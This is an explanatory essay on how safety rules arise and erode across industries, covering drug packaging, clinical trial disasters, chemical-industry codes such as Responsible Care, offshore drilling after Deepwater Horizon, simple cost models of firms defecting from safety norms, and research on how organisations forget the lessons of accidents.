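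The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) made sealing compulsory, more than twelve years after Elsroth's death. The FDA thought it was still worth compelling the last few companies because a poisoner could fill their unsealed capsules with poison and swap them for sealed capsules that looked similar. Even when most companies follow a voluntary practice, the few that don't can endanger the other companies' customers.

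### Unreported harms in gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified cold virus into the artery supplying his liver, to test whether it could safely deliver a working gene. He died four days later. In *The Gelsinger Case*, Steinbrook calls his death the first directly attributed to gene transfer.

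The university stopped that trial. In the following weeks the FDA also had the drug company Schering-Plough halt two cancer trials that used a similar virus. On 21 January 2000 the agency suspended all eight trials at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). A two-month inspection had found "numerous serious deficiencies" in how the institute monitored Gelsinger's trial (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Govt suspends U gene therapy research*, 2000). For example, the researchers had failed to report promptly that earlier volunteers had suffered serious liver reactions. The institute admitted some departures from the trial's protocol but denied that they had caused the death (The Pennsylvania Gazette, *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*). The university later closed the programme.

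Federal agencies then found that late reporting was normal throughout the field. According to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly, as the rules required. Many of the volunteers were already seriously ill, so the treatment probably did not cause most of these deaths and illnesses, but regulators could not judge that without the reports.

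The reporting rule existed before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had missed its deadline in about 94 percent of cases. Anyone in a shop can see whether a package is sealed, but outsiders cannot see that a researcher has failed to file a report, so a reporting rule depends on somebody checking the records. After 2000 the agencies monitored trials more closely, and the main change after Gelsinger's death was therefore better enforcement of an existing rule.

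### Dosing one volunteer at a time

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in a trial at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. Six received TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero that acted on the immune system, and two received a placebo. The drug had never been given to humans before. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before it was clear that the first was seriously ill. All six suffered multiple organ failure, as the BMJ reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They survived, some with long-term damage.

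If the staff had treated one man and waited until the next day, the other five would have escaped harm. The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group advised researchers in trials like this one to give the first dose to a single person and leave enough time for any reaction to develop (Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*).

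The group also recommended a different way of choosing the first dose. TeGenero had given the volunteers one five-hundredth, relative to body weight, of a dose that monkeys tolerated, but the antibody acted far more strongly on human immune cells than on those of monkeys. A task force of British drug and biotechnology companies proposed starting from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, and Duff's group adopted the idea. The group also recommended that regulators take outside expert advice on riskier drugs and that researchers consider carefully whether to use healthy volunteers at all, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial catastrophe lends impetus reform* reports that the group also wanted companies to share information about unpublished trials, including adverse reactions.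 The Royal Statistical Society (2007) published its own report on how to design first-in-human trials.

In July 2007, sixteen months after the trial, the European Medicines Agency adopted a guideline that included the staggered first doses and the more cautious way of choosing them. A guideline is weaker than a law because companies may depart from it if they can justify doing so. But they have a strong reason to comply, because they can't start a trial in Europe without a regulator's approval.

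The next disaster exposed a gap in this advice. In January 2016 the French company Biotrial was testing a drug called BIA 10-2474 in Rennes for its Portuguese maker, Bial. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses and smaller repeated doses without serious harm. Six men then began taking 50 milligrams a day on the same schedule. On the evening of the fifth day, 10 January, one of them went to hospital. The next morning the staff gave the others another dose. The hospitalized man died a week later, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

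The 2007 guideline dealt mainly with the first time anyone takes a new drug, but by January 2016 volunteers had been taking BIA 10-2474 for months. Staggering the first doses by a day would not have revealed a reaction that took five days to appear. The organisers could therefore follow the advice on first doses and still expose six people together to a repeated dose that nobody had taken before. If one man had started a week before the rest, the others would probably have escaped harm. Even without that delay, the staff could have stopped dosing the others once the first man to fall ill was in hospital. French government inspectors criticised them for carrying on, for not properly informing the other volunteers about his illness, and for waiting several days to tell the regulator.

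The European Medicines Agency then revised its guideline. The original covered only first-in-human trials, while the draft revision covered "first-in-human and early clinical trials". Eddleston (2017) commented on the draft on behalf of British pharmacologists in *Submission of comments on 'Draft guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate*. The final version, also from 2017, gave more advice about repeated doses and when to stop a trial.

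The 2016 trial shows how narrowly people can apply a lesson once it is written down. In 2006, the reason to treat one person first was to learn what the drug did before exposing anyone else, and that reason applied equally to a new repeated dose in 2016. However, one trial cannot show how many companies followed the 2007 guideline.

### Do leading firms want binding rules?

A careful company has a commercial reason to welcome regulation. If it pays for safety and a competitor does not, the competitor can charge less. A binding rule makes both pay, and it may cost the smaller company more per item. Nature's Way planned to spend $350,000 on a machine to put bands on its capsules. Such a machine would cost one cent a bottle if a company used it for 35 million bottles, and a dollar a bottle if it used it for 350,000.

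The mid-1990s dispute over sealing capsules fits this argument well. Packaging World's *Drug makers worry over new FDA rules* reports that the trade association, by then called the Nonprescription Drug Manufacturers Association, supported compulsory sealing. Its members accounted for more than 90 percent of nonprescription drug sales. Small companies objected. A manager at Yerba Prima, which had 15 employees, called the proposal an unfair burden and estimated it would add one or two dollars to the cost of a bottle.

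The association also recommended a rule in 1982, but this is weaker evidence because Schweiker had already ordered the FDA to write one and Cook County had passed its own ordinance. Companies could realistically choose only between one national rule and many local ones. The association still valued national uniformity later, when it cited the packaging rule as a precedent in asking the FDA to override a California law on warnings (Pink Sheet's *FDA Regulations Should Preempt State Labeling Warning Requirements, P-A*).

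Manufacturers also had little reason to fear in 1982 that competitors would undercut them by leaving off seals, if a seal really cost only a cent or two. A more serious danger was that someone would poison a competitor's unsealed product and frighten customers away from the whole industry. In a 1986 Johnson & Johnson survey of 400 pain reliever users, 87 percent thought such a poisoning could happen with any brand of capsule.

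The clearest evidence against the claim comes from that year. Johnson & Johnson had given up a large part of Tylenol's sales while its competitors went on selling capsules, so it had the most to gain from a ban. Yet the trade association fought proposals to outlaw capsules, and Pink Sheet's *P-A Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort* reports that the association's chairman, James Luther, publicly thanked Johnson & Johnson for not asking the group to support a ban. Luther was also an executive at Sterling, which sold capsules, so he had his own reasons to oppose one. Johnson & Johnson may have lobbied for a ban elsewhere, but it did not do so through the association, the most obvious channel.

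Even in the 1990s, large drug manufacturers supported rules that mostly required what they were already doing and resisted those that would have forced them to change. Their association backed compulsory sealing, which most of the market had already adopted, but opposed a deadline for removing unsealed capsules from shops. It also called performance standards for packaging unnecessary (The Tan Sheet's *FDA Establishment of TRP Performance Standards*). When hospital pharmacists asked the FDA to extend the packaging rules to skin creams, toothpaste and insulin, the association objected that this would cost the industry an "immense" amount without making anyone safer (The Tan Sheet's *TRP regulation*).

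## Why firms defect from safety codes

A company that ignores a voluntary safety code breaks no law, unlike a drug manufacturer that leaves off a compulsory seal. Its competitors therefore have to give it some other reason to comply, and industries have differed greatly in how hard they tried.

### What a norm costs and what it saves

In a simple economic model, a company keeps a safety norm when

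$$c < \Delta p \cdot L + d \cdot F$$

Here $c$ is the yearly cost of following the norm, $\Delta p$ is how much the norm lowers the yearly chance of an accident, and $L$ is what an accident would cost the company. The last term is the expected penalty for defecting, where $d$ is the chance of detection and $F$ is the penalty that follows.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies are considering a safety norm that would cost each of them $10 million a year and cut its annual chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company that had it $600 million and each of its four rivals $150 million. Following the norm would save a company an average of $6 million a year, which is less than the $10 million it would pay, so it defects. But following the norm would also have saved its rivals a total of $6 million a year, so the industry would have saved $12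 million by spending $10 million.

The table shows one company's average yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with a situation in which nobody follows the norm.

| The company's choice | All four rivals follow the norm | No rival follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | +2 | −4 |
| Ignores it, with no penalty | +6 | 0 |
| Ignores it, with a 25 percent chance of a $40 million penalty | −4 | −10 |

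Without a penalty, the company is $4 million better off ignoring the norm, whatever its rivals do. It does best when it ignores the norm and they follow it, because it benefits from the trust their safety spending earns while spending nothing on safety. This is called *free riding*. If all five companies reason this way, none follows the norm, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if they all had.

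A 25 percent chance of a $40 million penalty costs a defector $10 million on average, which is enough to make complying the better choice. Any expected penalty above $4 million would be enough, so with a $40 million penalty the industry would need to catch slightly more than one defector in ten. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty imposed, so close inspection adds nothing to it if the industry never punishes defectors.

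A very large company may comply without any threat. If one of the five bought three of its rivals, it would bear their losses too, and following the norm at its original plants would save it $10.5 million a year. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson made this argument about collective action in general. It implies that the biggest companies will start a safety scheme even when they expect others to free ride.

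Joining a scheme is a separate decision from following its rules. Membership can reassure regulators and neighbours, and after an accident it can help a company argue in court that it was not negligent. These benefits are worth most to companies with bad records, which can get them without changing anything if nobody checks what members do. The worst performers therefore tend to join, a pattern called *adverse selection*.

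### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The American chemical industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, almost five years after the gas leak at Bhopal. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

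The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, made the code a condition of membership. The code had ten principles and six sets of management practices, with more than a hundred practices in total, on areas such as emergency planning, pollution and the safety of chemical processes. The practices specified what members had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

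Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who compiled the totals knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving one of its committees the names of lagging companies, and the committee's members urged those companies to do more. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Jennifer Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*, the association says it never expelled anyone, though some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure.

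### Who joined, and what happened to pollution

King and Lenox tested the code with the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size, line of business and the year.

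Only 130 of the companies belonged to the scheme in 1990, but they owned about a third of the facilities. Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other companies, as Olson's argument predicts. They also tended to work in more polluting parts of the industry and to emit more than similar companies. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

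King and Lenox found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by about 2. They suggested that the code may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, but they had no direct evidence of this. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the code did not measurably speed up its members' progress.

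Two economists, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, thought that even this was uncertain. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce are the ones that join, a simple comparison makes the code look worse than it is. If companies that would have cleaned up anyway join, it looks better. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of plants in earlier years. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80, as they explain in an early version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

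The study looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant being measured. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. When Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey does not by itself change the Louisiana plant's emissions. If those emissions change when Dow joins for this reason, the code is a more likely cause.

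The published study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The earlier version, with fewer plants, had found no average effect on pollution per employee, so the exact size of the increase deserves little confidence. But none of these studies found that the code reduced its members' pollution on average.

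### Why accidents were different

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) also examined accidents but found the opposite result. It followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per hundred plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Pairing members' plants with similar ones outside the scheme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per hundred plants.

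The larger estimate is shaky. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, describes a sample of 304 accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per hundred plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only after a correction for the kind of company that joins, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

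The model also implies that without the code, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per hundred plants each year, but 6.70 accidents of the types that the code covers most directly. This is impossible, because the second figure counts a subset of the accidents in the first. The direction of the effect may still be right, especially since the cruder method gives the same direction, but the figure of 69.3 percent is far too precise for the evidence.

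If both sets of results are roughly correct, the cost model can explain the difference. On this view, members followed the parts of the code that saved them money and neglected the rest. An accident destroys a company's own property, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits, so preventing one saves a lot. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can often prevent accidents fairly cheaply by focusing more on safety, and that workers will help because they are the ones at risk. Cutting pollution, however, often requires new equipment, and several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so emitting less of them saved a company little.

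The two results may also differ for statistical reasons. The accident study relied on a different reason for joining, the share of a company's emissions that federal law already required it to cut, and accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer could change its estimate considerably.

By October 2002, the industry was telling its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent body. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found that this change had no statistically significant effect on accidents. If members already had their own good reasons to prevent accidents, outside audits would have added little. Pollution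 would have been a better test of certification, since that was where members had fallen short.

### Schemes that expelled their members

Chemical distributors, which mostly buy from manufacturers and resell, had a stricter code. Their association launched it in 1991 and suspended several members for missing the first deadline for a self-assessment. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. It made on-site audits compulsory in 1998 and later expelled nine more companies for refusing them, but it never published the companies' names.

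Nash traces this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and each manufacturer was sending its own inspectors with its own questions. Distributors preferred a single audit that all their suppliers would accept. A distributor that failed to satisfy the manufacturers could lose its supplies, a far heavier penalty than losing trade association membership.

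Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade-association schemes suggests that expulsion also affects who joins. It covered more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the schemes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones had none. A comparison of only four schemes can't prove that expulsion made the difference, because the industries also differed in customers and public image.

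In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later drew a similar conclusion from the wider research. He says effective schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often have outsiders check compliance. INPO had the backing of the NRC, the nuclear regulator, and has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the agency. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

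### What the oil industry built after Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed eleven workers and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, which was drilling the well, and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It concluded that these mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry, and called for stronger regulation and for oil companies to police one another.

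Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* lists a safety institute for offshore drilling among the commission's main recommendations. The commission's example was INPO, which then inspected 104 reactors run by 26 utilities every two years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission wanted the offshore institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association and main lobbyist. The API had spent years opposing the kind of safety-management system that other countries required. It had also responded to the industry's previous major disaster, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, with a voluntary environmental code in 1990.

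In 2011 the offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute. The center shares lessons from incidents and accredits the outside auditors who examine companies' safety-management systems. The federal government had made these systems mandatory soon after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, so part of the center's work supports a legal requirement.

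| Scheme | Who belongs | Who checks | What a persistent laggard risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every nuclear utility | INPO staff and specialists from other plants | A poor rating in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance, action by the NRC |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | All members of the chemical manufacturers' association | The company itself, with optional outside review from 1994 | Pressure from other members |
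| Distributors' code | All members of the distributors' association | An outside auditor | Expulsion and the loss of suppliers |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Companies that choose to join | Outside auditors that the center accredits | At most, loss of membership |

The Center for Offshore Safety has much less power than INPO over a company that ignores it. A company can drill in American waters without belonging to the center. The center is also part of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies, whereas the nuclear industry lobbies through a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute. Many energy companies share a mutual insurer, Oil Insurance Limited, but it does not base their premiums on peer safety ratings, as the nuclear utilities' insurer does. These differences do not show that offshore drilling is less safe than it would have been under a body like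 INPO.

Competition was probably a bigger obstacle than the number of companies. Regulation had shielded the nuclear utilities from much of it, so they could share their methods and criticise one another at little commercial risk. Oil companies bid against each other for drilling rights and guard what they know about the geology. The number of companies cannot have been the main obstacle, because Heflin and Wallace's study of share prices after the spill included 29 that drilled offshore in American waters, about as many as there were nuclear utilities.

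Utility executives thought the oil industry could have learned from theirs. In August 2010 Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that with a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), oil companies would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the Deepwater Horizon accident. Morris said that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately".

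### Refusers, quiet non-compliers and outsiders

*Open refusers* reject a requirement where their competitors can see it. Examples include the nine distributors that would not allow an auditor on site and the chemical manufacturers that reportedly resigned when their association pressed them. Open refusers are easy to identify, at least inside the industry, but expulsion is little punishment for a company that has already decided it can do without membership.

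*Quiet non-compliers* stay in the scheme and do less than they promised. Nash reports that researchers interviewed staff at 16 medium-sized members of Responsible Care in 1995 and sorted the companies into four groups. "Drifters" said the code had little effect and mainly wrote down what they already did. "Promoters" used it to advertise their existing programmes. "Adopters" changed some of their practices, and "leaders" described a new way of thinking and spent heavily on it. Yet all 16 had begun auditing the companies that carried their chemicals, and nearly all had involved more employees in relations with the local community. Members were evidently more willing to act where outsiders could see the result or where a business partner did much of the work.

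Quiet non-compliers, such as Peach Bottom's owner, do the most damage to a scheme, since outsiders cannot tell them from the members that comply.

*Outsiders* never join. More than 1,300 of the 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's data were outsiders, mostly small companies or ones that made chemicals as a sideline. Many were free riders, but some outsiders, which Lenox calls "loners", do as much for safety as the best members. They may stay out because the code would disrupt their own management programmes, or because they don't want to be associated with a scheme full of poor performers. Membership is therefore an unreliable measure of defection, since it counts loners as defectors and misses members who don't follow the code.

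### Which causes matter most

Cost is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for why the same members, under the same code, seem to have prevented accidents but made no better progress on pollution. Weak monitoring and antitrust law cannot explain that difference, since both applied equally to the two parts of the code. However, this argument depends on the accident study, which is weak.

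Firms also defect because penalties are weak, and this matters more than weak monitoring. The chemical distributors' association was willing to expel members, and those that remained accepted outside audits. INPO, by contrast, inspected Peach Bottom thoroughly and knew what was wrong, but the plant's owner changed course only after the NRC had closed it. In June 2000, the board of the chemical manufacturers' association decided on a mild punishment: it would rank all 191 members on some aspects of the code and send them the list. Such embarrassment presumably works best on executives who meet often and care what their peers think, as nuclear utility executives did.

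Competition pushes companies both toward and away from compliance. A small manufacturer that competes on price may be unable to afford a practice that its rivals skip. But customers sometimes reward compliance. The American textile makers' trade association had an optional environmental code, which about a third of its members adopted. Those members tended to supply companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct.

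Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices or jointly boycott a rival, limits what an industry can do to defectors. A trade association that fined its members or organised a refusal to supply outsiders would risk prosecution. Some antitrust experts suspect that leading companies use safety codes to drive out cheaper rivals. But the distributors' association expelled twelve companies while subject to the same laws, so these laws cannot explain why the chemical manufacturers expelled none. Enforcers had become more receptive to self-regulation over time, according to an account published by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces these laws. Antitrust worries probably explain why penalties stay small better than why an association imposes none.

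Finally, managers may sincerely believe the danger is smaller than their critics think. In the invented example, a manager who believed the norm cut the risk by two percentage points would expect to save $12 million and would follow it without any threat. One who believed it cut the risk by half a point would expect to save $3 million and would see it as a waste of money. Such disagreements are hard to settle because a company can run a dangerous operation for decades without an accident. The commission on Deepwater Horizon described a "false sense of security" that had grown in the absence of major crises, and it found the same complacency in the government. Officials did not have BP's reasons to save money on the well, so some of the misjudgement was probably sincere.

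It is harder to believe a company is sincere about safety when its own files contain evidence of danger. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the rig's owner, Transocean, had a survey of its crew in which about 46 percent of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

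## How quickly safety effort fades

Whether a company keeps a safety norm depends partly on how dangerous its managers think the work is. That belief is usually strongest just after an accident and weakens as years pass without another. Public attention fades much sooner, while a practice built into equipment or a long contract can outlast both. Estimates of how quickly an accident's effects fade therefore depend heavily on whether researchers measure managers' beliefs, public attention, or company practices.

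### Public attention, managers' beliefs and routines

Public interest in a disaster can fall sharply within days. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, counted daily visits to Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. Visits usually peaked within five days of the article's creation and then fell steeply. The first burst of interest typically lasted three to ten days. Among crashes that killed more than about 40 people, deadlier ones drew more readers, but interest in them faded just as fast. Visits to an encyclopedia are a weak sign of concern, and investigations and court cases continue long after the visits drop.

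Increases in managers' estimates of risk last longer. Researchers can't observe these estimates directly, so *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) compares the cash reserves of American companies just outside a hurricane's path with those of companies farther away. A hurricane that misses a company provides no new information about the chance that the next one will hit it. Yet the nearby companies increased their cash by 1.1 percent of their total assets, about $15 million on average. Their reserves grew for a year and were back to their old level about 21 months after the hurricane.

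Banks returned to normal interest rates even sooner after natural disasters. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, studied loans to American companies around 40 natural disasters between 1987 and 2017. Banks charged companies near but outside a disaster area an extra 0.13 percentage points in interest, and this surcharge disappeared within a year. It was larger after disasters with more news coverage. It was smaller when more lenders shared the loan, which suggests that group decisions restrain overreaction.

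A belief has longer-lasting effects when people do not have to act on it repeatedly. American homeowners must renew their flood insurance every year. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) found that the share of homeowners with a policy rose by 9 percent after a flood, then declined steadily, with no detectable effect after nine years. The decline was faster in growing communities, probably because newcomers had not seen the flood. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed policies would keep more people insured.

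*Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) defines organisational forgetting as an organisation's unintended loss of knowledge or practices. The knowledge and the practice can disappear at different times. Staff may follow a protocol for years after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, and then nobody can defend it when a manager proposes to cut it.

A safety practice can also continue in name while its standard slips. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion in the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights, but NASA came to treat it as acceptable because those flights had returned safely. The night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to show that the shuttle was unsafe,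 whereas those who wanted to fly had once had to show that it was safe. The paper is mainly about AI companies. It argues from three disasters and does not estimate how often or how quickly standards slip in this way.

### Coal mines, rockets and drug companies

The clearest timeline comes from American coal mines. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, used federal accident records from 1983 to 2006 to test whether a fatal accident makes another one less likely. The data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. For two years after a fatal accident, the same mine was about 85 percent less likely to have another. This effect then weakened and was gone by about the fifth year. A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by only 7 percent, for one year.

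Madsen measured forgetting by the accident rate's return to its old level, which cannot show whether miners had become careless, experienced people had left or inspectors were visiting less often. Madsen suspected staff turnover, which was 37 percent a year in mining. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the original workforce would remain after five years.

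The 85 percent figure is less certain than the sample size suggests because it depends on few accidents. The average mine had one fatal accident every 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have seven or eight in two years, so an 85 percent fall means about six fewer accidents. Mines that have had an accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, which would make the number higher, but still small.

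Madsen and Vinit Desai estimated the speed of forgetting directly in a 2010 study of more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries, 426 of which failed. Models of this kind treat an organisation's knowledge as a stock that loses part of its value each year:

$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + F_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the knowledge gained from failures up to year *t*, $F_t$ is the number of new failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of last year's knowledge that remains. The researcher looks for the value of $\lambda$ that best predicts whether later launches succeed. *Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, reports that after one year organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. At constant rates, knowledge from a failure would halve in about six years and knowledge from a success in less than eight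 months.

A narrow escape counts as a success in such data, and organisations often treat it as one too. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated little. The following year the same problem destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended flights and investigators recommended 29 changes only after this loss, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts.

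The study of drug companies measured effort instead of accidents. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue that companies swing between safety and other goals, such as innovation. They followed 146 companies from 1997 to 2004, and 48 of these had a serious error, such as a drug withdrawn for safety reasons or a new boxed warning on a label. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that these companies then applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles about new trials. Both changes shrank as time passed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*

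This supports the idea that safety competes with other work for the same people and money. Polidoro said that no company in the sample excelled at both. But some of the extra testing may not have been voluntary. The study also counted an FDA refusal to approve a drug as a serious error, and a company whose drug is refused may need more trials to win approval. Its testing would then drop when those trials ended, even if the company had not forgotten the error.

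Liu and Triantis turned this theory into a computer simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, with attention and knowledge fading separately. An error raises attention, which soon starts to fade, but knowledge keeps growing as long as attention exceeds it. A company can therefore keep improving at safety after its attention has peaked. In the simulation, companies that emphasise safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The model contains no new data, so it shows what the theory implies but cannot confirm the theory.

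### A flaw in the usual statistics

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common way of measuring learning can detect learning in random data. The method predicts each outcome from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. Between one failure and the next, the count of failures stays the same while the count of successes rises, and the run always ends in a failure. Accumulated successes therefore appear to raise the risk of failure and accumulated failures appear to lower it, even if every outcome is due to chance.

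The paper demonstrated this with sets of 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, and often found statistically significant "learning". It then applied the usual method to American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The method again found strong learning from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in the random data. In a better test, a death within a day of one transplant did not make the same hospital's next transplant safer. If anything, the next patient's risk was slightly higher.

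The paper lists Madsen and Desai's rocket study as an example of the method, but notes that the extra controls in such studies may reduce the problem. It urges caution about these studies and does not claim to refute them. The 89 percent figure deserves the same caution because it comes from a model of the same general kind. The paper does not list Madsen's coal study, but its list is only a selection.

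### The cost model with a fading belief

In the simple cost model, a safety norm can end because managers' belief in its benefit fades. In the invented example, the norm costs a company $10 million a year and an accident would cost it $600 million. Without a penalty for defecting, managers keep the norm only while they believe it cuts the yearly chance of an accident by more than 10/600, or 1.67 percentage points.

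Suppose that just after an accident they believe the cut is three points, and that this belief halves every two years. The norm then seems to save $18 million a year at first. After *t* years the company drops it, when

$$t = 2\log_2\!\left(\frac{18}{10 - dF}\right)$$

where $dF$ is the expected yearly penalty for defecting, in millions of dollars. With no penalty, the answer is about 1.7 years.

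| Situation | Believed cut in risk when the company stops | Time until it stops |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.67 points | 1.7 years |
| Expected penalty of $4 million a year | 1.00 point | 3.2 years |
| Expected penalty of $8 million a year | 0.33 points | 6.3 years |
| Expected penalty above $10 million a year | – | Never |
| Penalty that starts at $10 million and halves every two years | 1.07 points | 3.0 years |
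| No penalty, but equipment already bought and only $2 million a year to run | 0.33 points | 6.3 years |

A steady penalty keeps companies following a safety norm after their managers have stopped believing in it. A penalty that weakens as fast as the managers' belief makes the norm last little more than a year longer, so an inspector who loses interest along with everyone else is of limited use. Safety equipment stays in use because the company has already paid for it and saves little by switching it off.

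In this model, a company's belief declines gradually, but the company stops the practice all at once. If companies have different costs, some will stop earlier than others, and the industry's accident rate will stay low for a while before rising. The coal mines Madsen studied roughly followed this pattern, with about two years of strong protection and then a decline, although the model is too simple for the resemblance to prove much.

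### What enforcement changes

Outside enforcement can spread a lesson as well as preserve it. In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found that American freight railroads between 1975 and 2001 learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. The lessons spread mainly through recommendations and rules from outside agencies that had analysed the accidents.

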